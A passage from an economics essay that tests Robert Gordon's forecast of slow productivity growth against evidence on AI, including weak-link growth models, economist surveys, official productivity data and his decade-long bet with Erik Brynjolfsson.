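Gordon also tried to quantify Mokyr's claim that technology could change life as much in the "foreseeable future" as it had in the 150 years since the Civil War. He took the foreseeable future to mean 50 years, and calculated that productivity would have to grow by 6 percent a year, three times its average since 1865. This absurd-sounding rate depends on the horizon Gordon chose. Over 100 years, it would be about 3 percent, close to what the United States achieved from 1920 to 1970. Mokyr was also writing about changes in life rather than productivity, and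 Gordon himself holds that productivity figures missed much of the earlier change.

Gordon's better argument is that new ideas have become harder to find. He cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and coauthors on computer chips, whose density has doubled about every two years. Keeping up that pace took 15 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, an increase of roughly 6 percent a year.

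AI might reverse this trend if it does research cheaply. Baily and colleagues call such a technology an "invention in the method of invention" and find suggestive evidence that generative AI is one. An ordinary invention raises productivity growth only while it spreads, but a better way of doing research can keep growth higher for much longer. The task-share formula leaves this out because it counts only savings on work that people already do.

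A direct test is how much research AI can now do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on the training of new models but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

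A doubling in seven months strongly supports Mokyr's claim that new tools can speed up research, but it is weaker evidence about growth in the whole economy. AI research happens mostly on computers, where an agent can test its work in minutes, while a drug trial has to wait for patients to respond. Finishing more tasks is also not the same as making more discoveries. And if other fields resemble chips, a one-time doubling of research effort would offset only about eleven years of growth in the effort needed to sustain progress. After that, AI would have to keep improving researchers' output, which is possible, but one company's results over seven months cannot establish that it will.

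### Tasks that hold back the rest

Some economists expect rapid progress in AI and still forecast slow growth for decades. The best-developed version of this argument is in Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, which the National Bureau of Economic Research published in November. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, treat production as a chain of essential tasks in which the weakest links limit the whole. A simplified version of their formula is:

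output = 1 ÷ (1/task 1 + 1/task 2 + … + 1/task n)

Suppose there are ten tasks and each one yields 10 units. Total output is then 1. If machines could do one task in unlimited amounts, output would rise only to 1.11. Unlimited amounts of five tasks would double output to 2, and nine would raise it to 10. Output becomes unlimited only when machines take over the tenth. (The simplified formula assumes an elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another, of one-half. The general argument holds for any value below one.)

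In a March 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti applied the idea to American history. They estimated that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 percent of subsequent TFP growth in private business would have disappeared, even if the machines had kept improving. This offers another explanation for why computers had less effect than many expected, since the other tasks eventually limit the gains from very fast progress in a few. The estimate is rough, though, because Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT identify which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic".

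Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend heavily on how quickly automation spreads. If AI follows past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite in the model around 2060. They warned in the draft that these numbers might change. Growth speeds up in both cases, whereas Gordon expects it to stay near its recent pace. The forecasts therefore support his caution about the next decade or two much more than his view of AI as a minor technology.

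Critics mostly dispute the timing. *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a July 2026 blog post, describes a later version of the fast scenario in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Its author expects at least 30 percent by then, because AI will automate the remaining tasks sooner. The formula shows that the last tasks matter most, but it doesn't predict when machines will be able to do them.

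The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas also accept that AI is improving explosively. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider annual growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline. Although this forecast is cautious by the standards of AI companies, it is high by Gordon's, since it exceeds the 3.7 percent a year by which American GDP grew from 1920 to 1970.

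Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist, is closer to Gordon, which is surprising given his earlier forecast. In 2013 Frey and Michael Osborne predicted that 47 percent of American jobs could disappear within twenty years. In a 2018 paper, Gordon called them the most vocal of the "job alarmists" and pointed out that the economy had added 10.1 million jobs in the four years after their warning. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that the United States would be lucky if AI matched even the short productivity revival that computers brought.

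His reason is what he calls the "verification tax". A spreadsheet does its arithmetic correctly, but AI can produce a convincing answer that is wrong, so someone with expert knowledge has to check it. If AI cuts the time to draft a contract from ten hours to one, but checking the draft takes six hours, it saves three hours, not nine. Frey's example is the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed a court motion containing citations that AI had made up. Opposing lawyers found the errors before the firm did.

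This explains why the customer service agents gained so much. Their tasks were standardized and their answers were easy to judge. By contrast, a randomized trial found that experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 percent longer when they could use AI. But that trial tested tools from early 2025, and AI agents have improved a great deal since. Checking may also get easier, particularly in software, where automated tests catch many mistakes. Frey's argument is more convincing for law and medicine, where a person must take responsibility for the result and an error may not show up for years.

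### Where other economists stand

Gordon's view can be compared with the predictions in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. In every group, the median forecast for annual GDP growth in 2030 was 2.5 percent, compared with about 2 percent in typical government and private forecasts.

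These figures are for GDP growth, which includes growth in hours worked, while Gordon's argument is about output per hour. From 2006 to 2016, total hours grew by 0.38 percent a year. If hours grew at that rate again, GDP growth of 2.5 percent would mean productivity growth of about 2.1 percent. That is double the rate Gordon found for 2006 to 2016 and somewhat above the 1.75 percent of 1970 to 2006. The typical economist is therefore more optimistic than Gordon, but still expects productivity to grow much more slowly than it did from 1920 to 1970.

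Many of the economists' reasons resemble Gordon's. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, mentions the decades that passed before electricity and cars raised productivity, an aging population, and tasks that still depend on people. The economists gave these reasons even though they put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61 percent. Even the moderate scenario includes AI that can do five days of a programmer's work and robots that can do basic chores at home. Around the time his book appeared, Gordon told SupplyChainBrain that teaching a machine to fold laundry was "almost impossible".

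The economists gave a 14 percent chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI could run a company as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all household and industrial work. Their median forecast for GDP growth in that scenario rises to 3.5 percent a year. This is modest compared with AI companies' predictions and slightly below the average for 1920 to 1970, when hours worked grew by 0.89 percent a year. In the rapid scenario, however, the economists expect the share of adults in the labor force to fall from about 62 to 55 percent by 2050. Even if hours kept growing at 0.38 percent a year, output per hour would have to rise by about 3.1 percent a year to meet that forecast, faster than the 2.82 percent that Gordon credits mainly to the great inventions.

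The economists were very unsure of this forecast. Their 80 percent range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress runs from 1 to 7 percent. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve.

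## What productivity has done since 2020, and the bet that tests Gordon's forecast

Gordon and Brynjolfsson had made a bet on productivity growth by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Under the terms on Long Bets, a website for long-range public wagers, Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in private nonfarm business grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The loser gives $400 to charity.

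Digital Economy Dispatches' *Will AI Revolutionize the Economy?* (2024) summarizes both sides' reasons. Brynjolfsson argued that AI was changing many industries and speeding up discovery, and that firms were close to the rising part of the J-curve. He also expected a temporary lift from pandemic relief spending and the rapid move online. Because relief spending has little to do with AI, the bet was not purely a test of the technology.

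Gordon replied that the boost from computers had faded by 2005, that more robots had not revived manufacturing, and that productivity had grown by only 1.1 percent a year in the 2010s. Andrew McAfee, who has written books and founded a company with Brynjolfsson, notes in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026) that growth would have to rise by more than 60 percent from that rate for Brynjolfsson to win. But Gordon's figure was low. Syverson puts growth in the 2010s at about 1.5 percent, and from there it would have to rise by only a fifth.

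### What Gordon needs from the rest of the decade

The official figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on November 5.

| Period | Labor productivity growth in nonfarm business (% a year) |
|---|---|
| Early 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| 2023 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.2 |
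| 2025 | 2.3 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

Productivity growth since 2019 is clearly faster than in the previous business cycle, but it only equals the average since 1947. Gordon has been right about factories, at least recently. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.4 percent in 2023, then rose by 0.3 percent in 2024 and 1.8 percent in 2025.

The simplest way to score the bet is to count the 40 quarters of growth after the end of 2019. Twenty-seven of them have passed, at an average annual rate of 2.2 percent, and 13 remain. The rate at which the decade would average exactly 1.8 percent is:

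(40 × 1.8 − 27 × 2.2) ÷ 13 = 0.97

Gordon therefore wins only if productivity grows by less than about 1.0 percent a year from now until the end of 2029. If it grew by 1.5 percent a year, as in the 2007–2019 cycle, growth would average 1.97 percent over the decade. Even at the 1.1 percent Gordon cited for the 2010s, the average would be 1.84 percent, and Brynjolfsson would narrowly win.

This calculation starts from the level of productivity at the end of 2019. Starting from the first quarter of 2020 instead leaves 39 quarters, of which 26 have passed. If the average so far were still 2.2 percent, Gordon would need growth to average below 1.0 percent over the remaining 13 quarters to win. Rounding matters slightly more, because the published 2.2 could be anything from 2.15 to 2.25, which puts the threshold between about 0.9 and 1.1 percent. The bureau's quarterly figures also include government-run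 enterprises such as the Postal Service, which the bet excludes by specifying "private", but these are too small to change the result much.

Revisions could also move the threshold. The bureau will publish revised third-quarter figures on December 8, 2026. Cutting that quarter's 3.6 percent annualized growth by one percentage point would raise Gordon's threshold by less than 0.1 points. Annual revisions can have a larger effect because they change several years at once. In March 2025, Marketplace reported the Labor Department's figure for 2024 as 2.7 percent. The bureau now puts it at 3.2 percent.

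Growth below 1 percent for three years would be unusual, but it has happened before. In his 2016 essay for the IMF, Gordon wrote that productivity had grown by only 0.5 percent a year over the six years to 2015. Three years at that rate would bring the decade's average down to about 1.65 percent and win him the bet. By August 2026, only 14 forecasters had answered the question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* on the forecasting site Metaculus. They gave Brynjolfsson a 66 percent chance. The bureau has since raised its growth figures for both 2024 and 2025 by 0.2 points, so that estimate now looks low.

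A recession that began in 2029 could help Brynjolfsson. If firms again cut more jobs than they needed to, as Gordon and Sayed found they did in 2008–09, output per hour would rise at first, which could raise the final figure.

### How Gordon's own forecasts have done

Gordon lowered his productivity forecasts during the weak 2010s. In 2010, he predicted growth of 2.05 percent a year in nonfarm private business from 2007 to 2027, which would have put him on Brynjolfsson's side of the bet. In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), he forecast 1.3 percent for the total economy over the 25 to 40 years after 2007. In his 2016 book, he lowered the forecast to 1.20 percent for 2015 to 2040.

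The later two forecasts cover the total economy, so they must be converted before they can be compared with the record. The 2010 paper put growth 0.35 percentage points lower in the total economy than in business, and the table assumes the same gap for the later forecasts. The outcomes combine the official rates for the two business cycles, and the last one also uses Syverson's 1.5 percent for the late 2010s.

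| Forecast | Total economy (% a year) | Nonfarm business (% a year) | Nonfarm business so far (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 paper, for 2007–2027 | 1.7 | 2.05 | 1.75 |
| 2014 paper, for 25–40 years after 2007 | 1.3 | about 1.65 | 1.75 |
| 2016 book, for 2015–2040 | 1.20 | about 1.55 | about 1.9 |

So the 2010 forecast was too optimistic. For it to come true, productivity would have to grow by about 6.5 percent a year until the end of 2027. The 2014 forecast has been close, while the book's forecast has so far been too low by roughly a third of a percentage point. The book's forecast has 14 years left, and would come true if productivity growth in nonfarm business averaged about 1.3 percent from now on.

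The book's forecast went wrong in its choice of which years to average. Gordon averaged productivity growth over 1970–1994 and 2004–2015, which gave 1.38 percent, then subtracted 0.18 points because education was improving more slowly, leaving 1.20 percent. He left out 1994–2004 because he thought the boost from computers was unlikely to recur. If he had used his average for all of 1970–2014, 1.62 percent, the same subtraction would have given 1.44 percent, or about 1.8 percent in nonfarm business, which is also the threshold in the bet.

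Gordon expected AI, along with robots, 3-D printing and driverless vehicles, to help make output per hour 35 percent higher in 2040 than in 2015. But by leaving out the computer revival, he assumed that AI would not bring another decade like it. He and Brynjolfsson disagree about that assumption.

### Whether AI caused the pickup

The early pandemic figures are weak evidence about technology. In a 2022 paper, Gordon and Sayed attributed the 2020 jump in output per hour to the same pattern of excessive layoffs, followed by a reversal as firms rehired. In his August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson also treats the rise and fall as mostly a measurement effect. He dates the real improvement from mid-2022, and productivity has grown about 2.2 percent a year since then.

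That date makes it hard to credit generative AI with the pickup, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022 and spending on AI was then small relative to the economy. Syverson concludes that AI is unlikely to have been the only initial cause, though it may be contributing now. In their Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo and colleagues go further and attribute the pickup mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. But unlike Gordon, they think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

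Daniel Rock, who developed the J-curve with Brynjolfsson and Syverson, told McAfee that the AI now showing up in the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new. This explanation fits the timing but is hard to test. The rise in business formation and job switching during the pandemic, which Syverson mentions, fits the timing too. Gordon had blamed part of the earlier slowdown on a decline in new businesses, as the share of workers employed by firms no more than five years old fell from 19.2 percent in 1982 to 10.7 percent in 2011. By his reasoning, a revival in new businesses could have raised productivity.

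Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", when earlier spending on AI begins to pay off. New data showed that employers had added about 403,000 fewer jobs in 2025 than first reported, while GDP appeared to have grown at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. Output was growing with fewer workers than first reported, which meant higher productivity. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew about 2.7 percent for the year.

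Later figures weakened this argument. Frey reported that by May, official data showed productivity growing at an annual rate of only 1.8 percent in the fourth quarter. The bureau's latest revision raised its estimate for the whole year from 2.1 percent to 2.3. That is still good by the standards of the 2010s, but it is well below the 3.2 percent of 2024, and growth should have sped up if the harvest had begun in 2025.

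Others doubted the interpretation from the start. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* suggested that GDP might be growing because companies were building data centers rather than because AI was making anyone more productive. It also noted that Brynjolfsson had co-founded an AI consulting firm, which is a reason to check his argument carefully, but the revisions are a much stronger reason to doubt it.

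### Looking for AI industry by industry

If AI were responsible, productivity should have improved most in the industries that use it most. Syverson calculated how much each sector's contribution to national productivity growth changed between 2007–19 and 2019–25, then compared that change with the share of the sector's firms using AI. Sectors that used more AI tended to improve more, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, since it improved a lot but uses little AI. Excluding it more than doubles the correlation, although Syverson warns against dropping a case just because it is inconvenient.

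Retail also poses a problem for Gordon. In 2016 he said the industry was in "stasis" and had already made most of the gains from big-box stores and barcode scanners. Its recent improvement suggests that he underestimated what was left to gain from older technology.

Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found no sign of AI in the recent productivity gains. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (2026), he tested six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted where productivity had sped up by 2024 or where growth in working hours had slowed most. Hours slowed most in industries that had kept too many workers on the payroll through 2021. Luck concludes that firms were mostly working off this surplus, which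 raises output per hour without any new technology. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3 percent a year to about 5 percent.

Luck's explanation works better for the years since 2022 than for the period covered by the bet. Keeping surplus workers lowers productivity, and letting them go brings it back to normal. Between the end of 2019 and late 2026 the two effects should roughly cancel, yet productivity growth over the whole period was still 2.2 percent. Surplus workers could explain the difference from the previous cycle only if firms now employed too few people. Luck considers something like this possible, and calculates that if hiring returned to normal and fully reversed the gain, the federal government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over a decade than it now projects.

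He also cites a measure of TFP from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for how intensively firms use workers and machines. It rose by 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity rose by about 2.5 percent. This is the best evidence against a technology boom, but it covers only one year, and TFP leaves out gains from giving workers more equipment. If the J-curve is right, TFP would also look too low while firms are reorganizing around AI. Syverson looks at a longer period and finds that TFP has followed much the same pattern as labor productivity.

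The most promising sign of AI is in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centers. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010. The sector has only 1.8 percent of the country's jobs. Weighted by that share, the six extra points of growth would add about 0.1 points to the national rate. Weighting by output would give a larger figure, because the sector produces more per worker than most. Some of the rise may come from data centers, which need a lot of expensive equipment and few staff.

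### Why the bet cannot settle the argument about AI

Brynjolfsson could win the bet even if AI contributed almost nothing. He built part of his lead before generative AI spread, and he would keep it if productivity growth returned to its 2007–2019 rate. Gains from new businesses and better-run shops count toward his total as much as gains from AI.

Gordon could win the bet even if AI were changing business profoundly. Suppose true productivity grew by 2.5 percent a year until 2029, but firms put so much extra work into reorganizing around AI that measured growth was only 0.9 percent. Brynjolfsson, who helped to discover this effect, would then lose because of it. The unmeasured output would reach about 5 percent of the total by the end of the bet. Syverson and his coauthors found gaps larger than 10 percent for earlier technologies, though these took much longer to build up.

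Losing the bet would not refute Gordon's claim that AI will fall short of the great inventions. Productivity growth of 1.8 percent in nonfarm business corresponds to roughly 1.45 percent in the total economy, about half the 2.82 percent of 1920–1970. Matching that pace would take growth of about 3.2 percent a year in nonfarm business. The United States reached that rate in 2024, but not in 2023 or 2025.
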